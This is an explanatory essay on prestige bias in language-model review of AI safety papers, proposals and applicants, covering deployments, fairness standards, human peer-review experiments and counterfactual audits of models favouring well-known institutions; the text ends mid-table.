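# Prestige bias in automated review of AI safety research

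## Where AI systems review safety research, and how status can enter

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field relies on review, as other sciences do. Referees read papers for conferences, funders choose among proposals, and senior researchers decide what a group will try next. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work.

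An *automated reviewer* is a language model, alone or inside a larger program, that scores, ranks or comments on research. *Prestige bias* is a change in a reviewer's verdict caused by the status of the author or institution when the work is the same. Automation mostly changes the scale of the problem. A human referee who favors famous laboratories reviews a handful of papers a year, whereas one model can review a whole conference in a day and apply the same bias to every paper.

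### From text to verdict

In an automated review, a model receives the text under review (a paper, a research proposal, or a person's application) and instructions that specify the criteria to apply and the form of the answer. Some programs also let the model search the web or run code before it answers. The model then produces written comments, a score, or a choice between two items. A person or another program acts on that output, for instance by dropping everything below a cut-off.

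Accept-or-reject decisions reveal little about prestige bias when an AI reviewer accepts almost every paper. A famous name then has hardly any room to change the decision, and any favour would be visible only in finer scores. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, with instructions taken from the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper and the other two accepted about two-thirds, whereas the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. These models are old by now (GPT-5 was the newest), but the same difficulty applies to any reviewer that accepts almost everything.

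A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so its score can be read in two ways. The *hard rating* is the single score the model outputs. The *soft rating* is the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives 60% to a 6 and 40% to a 7. It outputs 6, and its soft rating is 6.4. If a better-known affiliation moves the split to 52% and 48%, the model still outputs 6, but the soft rating rises to 6.48.

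*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of how well models judge safety proposals, uses two methods to choose between a pair of proposals. The model either sees both and estimates the probability that each one wins, or it scores each one alone and the scores are then compared.

### Conference papers

The largest deployment of AI review that King and Worthington (2026) could cite in October 2026, in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI reviews took less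 than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper.

The program converted each PDF to plain text and then had the model criticise the paper in five rounds, on its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code when judging evaluations and correctness, and could search the web when judging significance, where it was told to cite only work published at relevant venues. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Another automated check looked for missing parts, ethical problems and reviews that revealed who the authors were, and a person inspected the cases it flagged.

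The organisers limited the influence of the AI reviews, which carried no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the responding committee members said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. A prestige bias in those reviews would therefore have had a limited direct effect on decisions, though across nearly 23,000 papers it would still reach many authors. AAAI is a general AI conference, so this evidence is about the review of AI research as a whole, not safety work in particular.

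Pressure to give AI systems a larger role in review will probably grow. King and Worthington compared AI reviews of 124 scholarly drafts with reviews by well-paid human experts. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews, which also contained incorrect claims about a third as often. But a reviewer can be better than experts at finding a paper's flaws and still defer to a famous name. Every manuscript was anonymous, so the study could not have detected such deference.

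### Proposals and applicants

The documented use of AI review goes further in fellowships than at AAAI-26. MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people per round with AI safety mentors, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026. According to MATS (2026), a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Model-graded rubrics then scored the rest, and only the highest scorers, roughly 600 people, went on to the mentors, who ranked them and made the final choice. On the empirical research track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The program also reduced the research skills score by up to 40% for applicants whose experience was far from the work they had applied to do.

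The screening model also made a recommendation for each pairing of applicant and mentor group, on a four-level scale from "strong reject" to "strong advance". MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 of these recommendations with what the mentors did. Mentors ranked 3.0% of the applicants the model had recommended advancing and 0.7% (6 of 803) of those it had recommended rejecting. MATS interprets this as evidence that the screen reliably catches the people mentors want. I would be more cautious, because the mentors could see the recommendations, and the comparison covers only applicants who had already reached the last stage, so it doesn't show how many good applicants the earlier cuts removed.

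[Correction: the sentence above that begins "I would be more cautious" came out garbled. It should read: "The evidence is weaker than that, because the mentors could see the advice, and because the comparison covers only applicants who had already reached the last stage."]

Safety funders have reason to want similar help. The Alignment Project, a grant programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in its first round and shortlisted 101. In 2025, staff at Manifund, a platform that distributes grants, built a tool called Manival. Its models search the web, score a project on chosen criteria such as the expertise of its leads, and pass the scores to another model for an overall evaluation. Its makers expected it to flag promising projects, not to make the decisions. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million safety round in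 2026 in which people still decide, with three named reviewers. The public record shows that AI has advised on safety grants, but letting it decide them is still only a proposal.

AI review has gone further in the neighbouring field of cybersecurity. CRANE, a network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before any human saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the review. UKRI itself plans to start with a retrospective trial, comparing what AI would have concluded about past applications with the actual decisions.

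In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six open-weight models score 2,267 UK applications. The best model's rankings correlated with those of individual reviewers at 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The reviewers' rankings correlated with one another at 0.24. For members of the final panels, the corresponding figures were 0.14 and 0.38. Yusuf thinks such scores might help to pick out the weakest proposals, but with agreement this weak, using them to remove half the applications would also remove many that a panel would have liked. The models were small, and stronger ones may do better.

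### Choosing directions inside automated alignment research

*Automated alignment research* is safety research in which AI systems propose, run or evaluate a large part of the work. It requires *research taste*, the ability to judge which untested ideas are worth pursuing.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a working system in which AI agents tried to reduce faults such as deception in small models. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the top one. A second model checked the code against the rules, then the agent trained the small model and a separate program measured the outcome.

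In one variant, an automated reviewer with web search rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100, and only proposals above 60 went on to training. The filtered search did better than the ordinary one on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and matched it on power seeking. Any preference the reviewer had for familiar-looking work could have changed which methods the agents tried, but it could not have raised a method's measured result.

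Letting AI steer a whole body of safety research is still a proposal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines a later stage in which agents invent new lines of research and propose directions within them, while humans allocate resources much as a funding body does.

### Research with a score and research that needs a judge

The agents in that experiment had a number to aim at. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

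(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If the untrained model scores 0.5, the trained one 0.8 and a perfect one 1, the method has closed 60% of the gap, whoever thought of it. Judgement does not vanish even here, since people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers.

Much of safety research has no such number. Baig and colleagues give the examples of forecasting the risks of future AI systems and detecting deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends. More generally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can safely deploy an advanced system where it could do serious harm to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and must judge what they can infer from the results about the system they care about. Experts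 can reasonably disagree about that, and they may err in the same direction.

Other sciences often recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it, as when physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can count on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. When no measurement settles a question, it is also tempting to judge a claim by the reputation of the people making it.

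### How status reaches the reviewer

A *status cue* is anything in the input that signals someone's standing. The obvious examples are names and affiliations on the title page. Applications also include publication records and references. MATS found that, among types of reference, those from AI safety organisations were the strongest signal for selection, but only a modest signal of how mentors later rated the fellows. Tools such as Manival also search the web for such information. One user reported that Manival had marked down an applicant for giving no information about the team's background, although the application contained plenty.

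Citations can also carry status. AAAI-26's instruction to cite only published work at relevant venues is a reasonable guard against poor sources, but much safety research first appears elsewhere. TASTE, for example, came out on a blog run by Anthropic's alignment researchers. A recognisable project, such as one that uses an unreleased model or an in-house tool, can also suggest who wrote a paper even when no authors are named.

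Tone is different because it need not reveal who wrote the text. *Confident framing* is wording that makes a claim sound more certain or important without adding evidence. Chen and colleagues guarded against it by requiring their agents to write neutral abstracts with "no selling" and no claimed outcome.

The last way status can enter is through the model itself. Developers commonly train language models on human choices between alternative answers, and Verma points out that the preferences of annotators and companies end up in the finished model. King and Worthington note scholars' worry that models also learn from human text to favour institution, seniority or fame. Such a preference affects a review only when the model's input contains cues to the authors' status, which is why journals and conferences try to remove those cues.

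In *single-blind* review, the reviewer knows who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewer is. *Double-blind* review, which AAAI-26 used, also hides the authors' names from the reviewer. The citations, projects and tone remain, and the blinding can fail through *re-identification*, when a reviewer recognises who wrote a paper without seeing the names. Bowkis and colleagues mention that language models can detect authorship from subtle clues. Web search may make this easier if a search for related work turns up a signed copy of the paper.

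An evaluator can test whether a cue changes the reviewer's verdict by running a *counterfactual audit*, which means giving the reviewer the same text several times and changing only that cue. An affiliation is easy to swap, but a recognisable project is much harder to disguise because removing the signs of who did it can mean changing the research itself.

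## Deciding what counts as bias, and the record of human reviewers

A counterfactual audit can show that a reviewer gave a paper a higher score because its author worked at Stanford, but not that the reviewer was wrong to do so. Two people may accept the audit's result and disagree about whether it reveals a fault, so anyone testing an automated reviewer has to decide beforehand what would count as a fault.

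Under the *same-text standard*, a reviewer is biased if changing only the author's identity changes the verdict. Under the *fair-weight standard*, a reviewer may use affiliation as evidence about the work, but is biased if they give it more weight than it deserves. The definition of prestige bias used so far follows the same-text standard.

### The case for judging only the text

The simplest argument is fairness, since two people who submit the same work deserve the same verdict. Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, argues that an editor wrongs an author whenever knowledge of who wrote a paper counts against it, even if the editor cares only about quality. He calls this an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge.

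A good record also partly reflects earlier favour. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the *Matthew effect*, in which famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. A reviewer that treats past acceptances and citations as evidence of quality counts some of that credit twice, and its verdict becomes part of the record that the next reviewer sees.

The same-text standard is also much easier to test, because a counterfactual audit is enough and the evaluator doesn't need to know how good the paper is. To apply the fair-weight standard, the evaluator must also know how much better the famous laboratory's work is on average and how accurately the reviewer judges papers. Evaluators can rarely get either figure in safety research, because the field has so few measured outcomes.

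### The case for using a laboratory's record

A paper leaves out a lot that bears on whether its result will hold up. Suppose a team reports that a new model deceived nobody in 500 test conversations. The reader can't see how many other prompts the team tried, whether anyone read the transcripts, or whether an earlier version of the test came out differently. A laboratory whose past results have survived scrutiny was probably more careful about these details. A reviewer who ignores that record discards evidence, which matters in safety research because a falsely reassuring result could lead to harm.

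Heesen states the argument mathematically, though he thinks acting on it wrongs unknown authors. In his model, an editor who cares only about quality receives a noisy report on each paper. If she knows the author, she also knows the average quality of the author's work; otherwise she knows only the average for the field. Her best estimate of the paper's quality is a weighted average of the report and whichever of these averages she has.

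Estimates for unknown authors therefore stay close to the field's average, so fewer of them exceed a high acceptance threshold. If the journal accepts less than half of what it receives, the editor will accept a larger share of papers from authors she knows, even if their papers are no better as a group than those from strangers. The papers she accepts from authors she knows will also be better on average than the ones she accepts from strangers.

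In Heesen's model, the editor's advantage shrinks as the reviewer's report becomes more accurate, and Heesen doesn't claim it for mathematics or parts of the humanities. The advantage also comes from knowing how good a particular person's work has been, which can count for or against them, and a university's name is much cruder information.

The main reply is that an author's track record adds little once a reviewer has the full text, because the methods, data and code let the reviewer check directly much of what a reputation only suggests. Uchida (2025) tested a version of this reply in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, using submissions to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Each of 657 submissions went to four randomly chosen reviewers, two who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Five years later, Uchida counted citations. Submissions from applicants at top-20 institutions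 averaged about 33, compared with 20 for those from lower-ranked institutions, so affiliation did predict citation counts.

But the blinded reviewers' scores predicted citations just as well as the scores of reviewers who had seen the names. Uchida could generally rule out that selecting papers by blinded scores alone would have reduced citations by more than about five per accepted paper. Once the analysis accounted for the blinded scores, accurate use of affiliation as a sign of quality explained essentially none of the gap in scores between institutions, because the text already contained whatever affiliation could have predicted.

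This is good evidence for the reply, especially because Cosyne's reviewers read two-page summaries, and a track record should add more to a summary than to a full paper. A second conference experiment, with 530 submissions, had a similar result. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues found that ratings with and without names were about equally good at predicting which submissions would eventually be published. But neither experiment measured whether the results held up. A careful laboratory might produce more reliable findings without producing more cited ones, and reliability matters more for safety work.

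### How much status a noisy reader can justify

A small calculation shows a consequence of the fair-weight standard that is easy to miss. Suppose papers from famous laboratories are better on average than papers from unknown ones by 0.3 standard deviations of the quality within each group. The reviewer's reading of a paper is right on average but noisy. Its reliability, r, is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences in quality. It is 1 for a perfect reader and close to 0 for one whose impressions are nearly all noise.

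The best estimate of a paper's quality is then

r × reading + (1 − r) × average of the paper's group.

If two papers make the same impression and come from different groups, their estimates differ by (1 − r) × 0.3. That is the status bonus a reviewer can justify. Set the group averages at +0.15 and −0.15, and take a paper with a reading of +1:

| Reliability r | Estimate if the laboratory is famous | Estimate if it is unknown | Justified status bonus |
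|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

A weak judge therefore has more reason than a good one to rely on status. To be rated equal to the other paper, the unknown laboratory's paper has to read 0.075 standard deviations better when r = 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations better when r = 0.2.

The estimates are right on average over all papers, but the errors fall unevenly. If a paper's true quality is +1, the weak judge underrates it even when the laboratory is famous, and underrates it more when the authors are unknown. For a bad paper, with a true quality of −1, the same judge gives an average estimate of −0.08 if the laboratory is famous and −0.32 if it isn't. The judge's noise therefore hurts good work by unknown authors most and helps bad work by famous authors most. So a reviewer can meet the fair-weight standard perfectly and still be bad at finding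 good ideas in unexpected places. It would get better at this by reading papers more accurately, not by setting the status bonus more exactly.

Human reviewers are closer to the weak judge. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, found a correlation of 0.38 between two blinded reviewers of the same paper, and Uchida found 0.23. If reviewers make independent errors, that correlation estimates r, and the justified bonus is 0.19 for the first study and 0.23 for the second. If reviewers share the same mistaken tastes, r is lower than the correlation. The gap of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real gap between safety laboratories could be larger, smaller or different for each kind of work.

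Someone who defends fair weights also has an arithmetical reason to hold individual reviewers to the same-text standard. Four independent readings with r = 0.38 have a combined reliability of about 0.71, which justifies a bonus of 0.09. If each reviewer adds 0.19, their average still includes 0.19, about twice as much as it should. It is safer for reviewers to report on the text, and for whoever combines the reviews to add the record once, if at all.

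Four runs of one model probably share many errors, so they are not equivalent to four independent reviewers. A model that gives the same score every time may be wrong every time, so agreement between its runs can't substitute for r.

### Whether favouring strong institutions is rational

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model review identical papers under different affiliations. The model gave slightly lower quality scores to papers attributed to less prestigious universities. The researchers consider two arguments that this behaviour is rational.

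Howell and colleagues accept that affiliation can be an informative shortcut in real life, where it may reflect resources and track record. In their experiment, however, the text was the same every time, so affiliation carried no further information about the work. They conclude that it acted as a marker of status, not as evidence.

That answer is weaker than it seems. The experimenters knew that affiliation was uninformative because they had assigned it at random, but nothing in the reviewer's input revealed this. A noisy reader with good reason to rate real submissions from Harvard a little higher would still do so if the experimenters secretly shuffled the names. Random assignment shows that the name caused the change, which is enough under the same-text standard. Under the fair-weight standard, the experimenters would also have to compare the size of the change with what affiliation really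 predicts. Howell and colleagues come closer to that comparison. They report that a related model, asked to invent academic CVs, exaggerated the real differences between universities and reversed the difference in tenure.

The other argument is that an editor who expects a stronger paper to arrive from a prestigious laboratory might reasonably turn down its weaker-looking one. Howell and colleagues reply that their model evaluated each paper alone, with no limit on acceptances, so waiting had no benefit. They add that waiting for a better paper might explain rejections but not lower quality scores, which were their firmer result. These replies refute the argument about waiting but not the argument from noisy reading, which doesn't depend on it.

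### Finished papers and proposals

The reply that the text is enough applies only to finished work. A reviewer of a proposal has to judge both the idea and the team's ability to carry it out. A plan to train a large model with a hidden goal and then test whether auditors can find it may be excellent but far beyond what the applicants can do. Their record is direct evidence of that ability. The same-text standard gives an odd result here, because identical plans have different prospects depending on whether the team has run such experiments before.

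So it makes sense to apply the same-text standard to the idea and the fair-weight standard to feasibility. Even for feasibility, a famous employer is a poor substitute for specifics, such as whether the applicants have trained models of that size before and have the computing power to do so again. If the proposer won't do the work, for example because AI agents will carry out whichever idea wins, the proposer's record and fame have little bearing on whether the project will succeed.

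Conferences are an intermediate case, because accepting a paper also means inviting a speaker. In Uchida's experiment, reviewers who saw authors' names scored students' submissions lower, and much of the difference came from how engaging they expected the talks to be. Such expectations may be unreliable, since author characteristics did not predict the quality of talks at the conference that Pleskac and colleagues studied. Uchida also found a gap between institutions that neither beliefs about quality nor other goals explained, which is consistent with a plain preference for top-ranked institutions.

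### Experiments on human reviewers

Researchers were running experiments on prestige in peer review decades before language models could review papers. In a notorious early experiment, recounted by Tomkins and colleagues, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published papers by authors from prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals, with invented authors at invented institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers recognised three. The other nine went through full review and eight were rejected, with reviewers often citing serious methodological flaws. However, the experiment had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under famous names, and peer review is noisy enough that some of the papers would have been rejected anyway.

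In *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, Blank (1991) reports an experiment in which the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 real submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. Referees who didn't know the author were more critical, and the journal accepted fewer of the papers they reviewed. According to the acceptance rates that Uchida reproduces from Blank's tables, authors at the highest-ranked universities did about equally well with their names visible (28.2%) and hidden (29.5%). Hiding names cut acceptance from 20.9% to 13.4% for the rest of the top 20, but only from 7.1% to 6.2% for the lowest-ranked group. Howell and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that blinding hurt authors from top-ranked institutions, but according to Blank's own summary, it hurt authors just below the top and those outside universities.

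Laband recounts in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* that the journal's editors voted for double-blind review after seeing these results. In 2011 the American Economic Association announced that it would end the policy, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain.

Blank compared different papers, so chance differences between them add noise. Kanu Okike, an orthopaedic surgeon, and colleagues avoided this problem by sending every reviewer the same invented manuscript, supposedly written by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike says that 62 reviewers saw the names and 57 did not. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports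 that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, against 68% of those who didn't. Reviewers who saw the names also scored the methods and other parts of the paper about one point higher out of ten.

Okike's team planted five subtle errors in the manuscript, and both groups of reviewers found fewer than one on average. There is no sign that the famous names made reviewers less thorough, although with so few errors found, a difference would have been hard to detect. The experiment compared famous names only with anonymity, so it doesn't measure any penalty for being obscure.

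Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how an author's prominence affects reviewers' recommendations. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, wrote a finance paper together and submitted it to a journal. The editors invited 3,299 researchers to review it and received 534 reports. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw Inoua's.

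Both names were true, so a reviewer following the fair-weight standard could have judged the paper somewhat differently depending on which was shown. But that can't easily explain why Smith's name also raised ratings of whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which a reader can judge without knowing who made them. Huber and colleagues suspect a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything else about their work.

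Names also affected who agreed to review. Among those who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's judged it less harshly than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. Among them, his disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant. An automated reviewer doesn't choose its papers, so unknown authors don't get this accidental protection.

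Tomkins and colleagues ran the experiment closest to AI research, at WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the programme committee in half, and each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who couldn't. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58 and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. These multipliers would raise a 25% chance of a favourable review to about 35%, 35% and 41%. The company figure is the most relevant to safety research, much of which comes from large AI companies, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.4.

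There are two reasons to treat these multipliers with care. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid more often for papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups of reviewers for a paper were not strictly comparable. The analysis also adjusts for a paper's quality using its two blinded reviewers' scores, which are noisy. If famous authors write better papers, the adjustment would have missed some of that difference, which would then have looked like bias. Uchida avoided the first problem by assigning reviewers at random and reduced the second by using each paper's two blinded scores to correct for noise in either one. The resulting effect was smaller and less certain, with hidden names cutting the gap between top-20 and lower-ranked institutions from 0.79 to 0.54 points on a ten-point scale, a change at the edge of statistical significance.

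### Why there is no single human baseline

These experiments can't supply a single number for human prestige bias to compare an AI reviewer against, because they changed different things. Okike's team compared showing the names of two celebrated surgeons with showing no names. Huber and colleagues compared a Nobel laureate with a beginner at the same university, which leaves out institutional prestige. Blank hid the names on submissions, whether or not they were well known. At Cosyne, reviewers saw names without affiliations and had to work out the institution for themselves.

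The outcomes also differ, and a journal's acceptance rate, a reviewer's recommendation and a score out of ten are hard to convert into one another. How much bias can affect a verdict varies too. Nearly half of the anonymous reviewers wanted to reject the paper by Smith and Inoua, so a name could easily change the verdict in either direction.

Other findings are weaker or contradictory. Okike noted that several earlier randomised trials in medicine had found no bias from showing reviewers the authors' names. A 2021 study of how reviewers judge abstracts stated its result in its title, which begins *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*. When ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, moved to double-blind review in 2018, prestige bias fell only moderately, and Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers disagreed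 more afterwards. This compared different years, so other changes may have contributed. Uchida's randomised experiment found no significant increase in disagreement.

After SIGMOD, a database conference, adopted double-blind review, one analysis found no effect on the success of senior authors, but a second analysis of the same data, using a more standard test, found that there was one. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* attributes such conflicts partly to the difficulty of running controlled experiments, since most cover a single journal or conference.

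An evaluator would have to give AI and human reviewers the same papers, with the same name changes, to find out whether the AI is more biased. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers and say they can't tell whether their model exaggerates, copies or softens the human pattern. None of the experiments above used safety papers. AI safety is a small field, so human reviewers may often guess who wrote an anonymous paper, which would make the blinded condition hard to set up.

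## Measuring the effect of names and institutions

Since the start of 2025, several groups have run counterfactual audits on language models, and most found that the models favour well-known universities. The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers counted, and the most striking figures are easy to misread.

### How a counterfactual audit works

The evaluator collects papers that the model is unlikely to have seen in training, usually recent ones, and removes the real author lines. The evaluator then makes several versions of each paper, with invented author lines that differ in one respect, such as "Olivia Johnson, MIT" and "Olivia Johnson, Savannah State University". The model reviews each version in a separate session with the same instructions.

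A formula from Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, shows why this works. In simplified form, they treat an AI reviewer's score as

score = a × quality + b × status + noise,

where a and b are the weights that the reviewer gives to quality and status. Among real submissions, quality and status may rise together, so a famous author's high score could come from either. Two versions of one paper have the same quality. Subtracting one score from the other therefore removes the quality term and leaves b times the difference in status, plus noise.

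A model's output is normally partly random, so the same prompt can produce a score of 6 on one run and 7 on the next. An evaluator can average over many runs or set the model to give its most probable answer every time. The second method removes the randomness, but the model remains sensitive to irrelevant details, so a score may change because the author line is different rather than because it is more prestigious. A good audit therefore uses several institutions at each level of prestige and checks whether the scores move in a consistent direction.

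Researchers also summarise the results in different ways. The *average gap* is the mean difference in score between the high-status and low-status versions. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the high-status version scores higher, by any amount. The *flip rate* is the share of papers whose accept-or-reject decision changes. The average gap and the win rate can indicate bias in opposite directions. Suppose the high-status version scores 0.01 points higher for nine papers out of ten and a full point lower for the tenth. Its win rate is 90%, but on average it scores about 0.09 points lower.

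### Nine models and 252 machine learning papers

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these audits. It covers 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, twelve from each of 21 sub-fields, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models reviewed the full text of every paper under eight strong institutions (including MIT, ETH Zurich and Tsinghua University) and eight weak ones (including the University of Rostock, the University of Lagos and Savannah State University). Each institution appeared once with a male name and once with a female one, giving 16 strong and 16 weak versions of each paper and 256 comparisons between them. The researchers prompted the models for a short, highly critical review and a rating from 1 to 10.

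The table gives the results for the accepted papers. The "share" columns, calculated from the published figures, show how often the strong institution got the higher rating when the two ratings differed. The audit has no soft ratings for the last two models.

| Model | Hard rating: strong wins / weak wins / tie (%) | Share | Soft rating: strong wins / weak wins / tie (%) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
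| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 74% | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 / 76.9 | 59% | 52.8 / 44.5 / 2.7 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 / 95.5 | 56% | 52.1 / 35.4 / 12.5 | 60% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5 | 72% | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9 | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 / 77.8 | 58% | 53.0 / 44.1 / 2.9 | 55% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 70% | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 | 63% |
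| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 61% | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | 77% | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | 71% | – | – |

Every model favoured strong institutions, even among the rejected papers. In significance tests on all nine models, chance was a very unlikely explanation. The models disagreed on gender. Mistral Small tended to rate female names higher, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite favoured male names in some comparisons. Because the method gave mixed results for gender, the consistent result for institutions is unlikely to be a by-product of it.

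For Ministral 8B, strong institutions won only 4.3% of hard-rating comparisons but 68.6% of soft-rating ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias. They suggest that later training, in which developers teach a model to behave acceptably, makes its final answers look neutral while the underlying preference remains.

Rounding is a simpler explanation. The researchers recorded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a rise of 0.01 counts as a full win. Hard ratings are whole numbers, so they usually stay the same, which counts as a tie. Any small preference will therefore look far more common in soft ratings than in hard ones, whether or not training has hidden anything.

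The share columns support this reading. If later training had removed the bias from the final answers, the few hard ratings that differed should have favoured strong and weak institutions about equally. For Ministral, 74% of them favoured the strong institution, close to the 72% for soft ratings. The hard ratings are more lopsided than the soft ratings in five of the seven models with both kinds. To show that training hides a preference, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training.

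Neither of Ministral's win rates measures the size of the gap. The hard ratings allow a rough estimate because they are whole numbers, so any two that differ are at least one point apart. If every win were by exactly one point, the average gap would be (4.3 − 1.5) / 100, or about 0.03 points on the ten-point scale, for Ministral and 0.18 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Some wins were by two points, so the true averages may be a little different, but they are still far smaller than a reader might first assume from the 68.6% win rate.

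Soft ratings are still worth collecting because they can reveal a small preference that would take thousands of papers to find in whole-number scores. They also matter directly if a program ranks papers by them, since a hundredth of a point can decide which of two nearly equal papers ranks higher. Evaluators who use them should report the average gap in points next to the win rate.

With the smaller DeepSeek model, the strong institution won 13.6% of hard comparisons and the weak one won 9.5%. Since the wins went in both directions, most of them show only that the model reacts to a changed author line. The difference of 4.1 percentage points is the only part that suggests a preference for prestige.

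### Separating the university from the country

The researchers matched the invented names to the country of each institution, so a paper from Lagos had a Nigerian author and one from Rostock a German author. This makes the author lines believable, but changing the institution often also changes the author's apparent nationality, which could itself affect the review. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite work by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, who found that an author's perceived nationality can shift a model's evaluation of a text.

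The results for individual institutions help to separate the two. The University of Rostock did best of the weak institutions for four of the nine models and second best for three more, which suggests that a European location helped. GPT-4o mini, for example, rated Rostock above a strong institution in 9.5% of comparisons and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia in only 5.3%. But country can't explain everything, because institutions with the same names from the same country had different results. TU Munich, which had the same German names as Rostock, won 16.5% of its comparisons with weak institutions. Savannah State University, which had the same American names as MIT, came last of all 16 institutions for five of the nine models.

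The audit detects an effect of the institution, but the average gap also includes some effect of country and author name. An evaluator can isolate the institution's effect by comparing universities within one country under identical author names.

### How many decisions change

Small differences in score matter only if they change what happens to a paper. To test whether they do, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for each model based on its ratings of papers with no author line. They then added a strong or a weak affiliation and counted how many decisions changed.

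| Model | Rejected papers that became accepts: strong / weak (%) | Difference (points) | Accepted papers that became rejects: strong / weak (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 7.1 / 4.8 | 2.4 | 19.0 / 23.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 6.3 / 3.2 | 3.2 | 17.5 / 23.8 | 6.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.4 / 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 / 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 16.7 / 10.3 | 6.3 | 10.3 / 17.5 | 7.1 |

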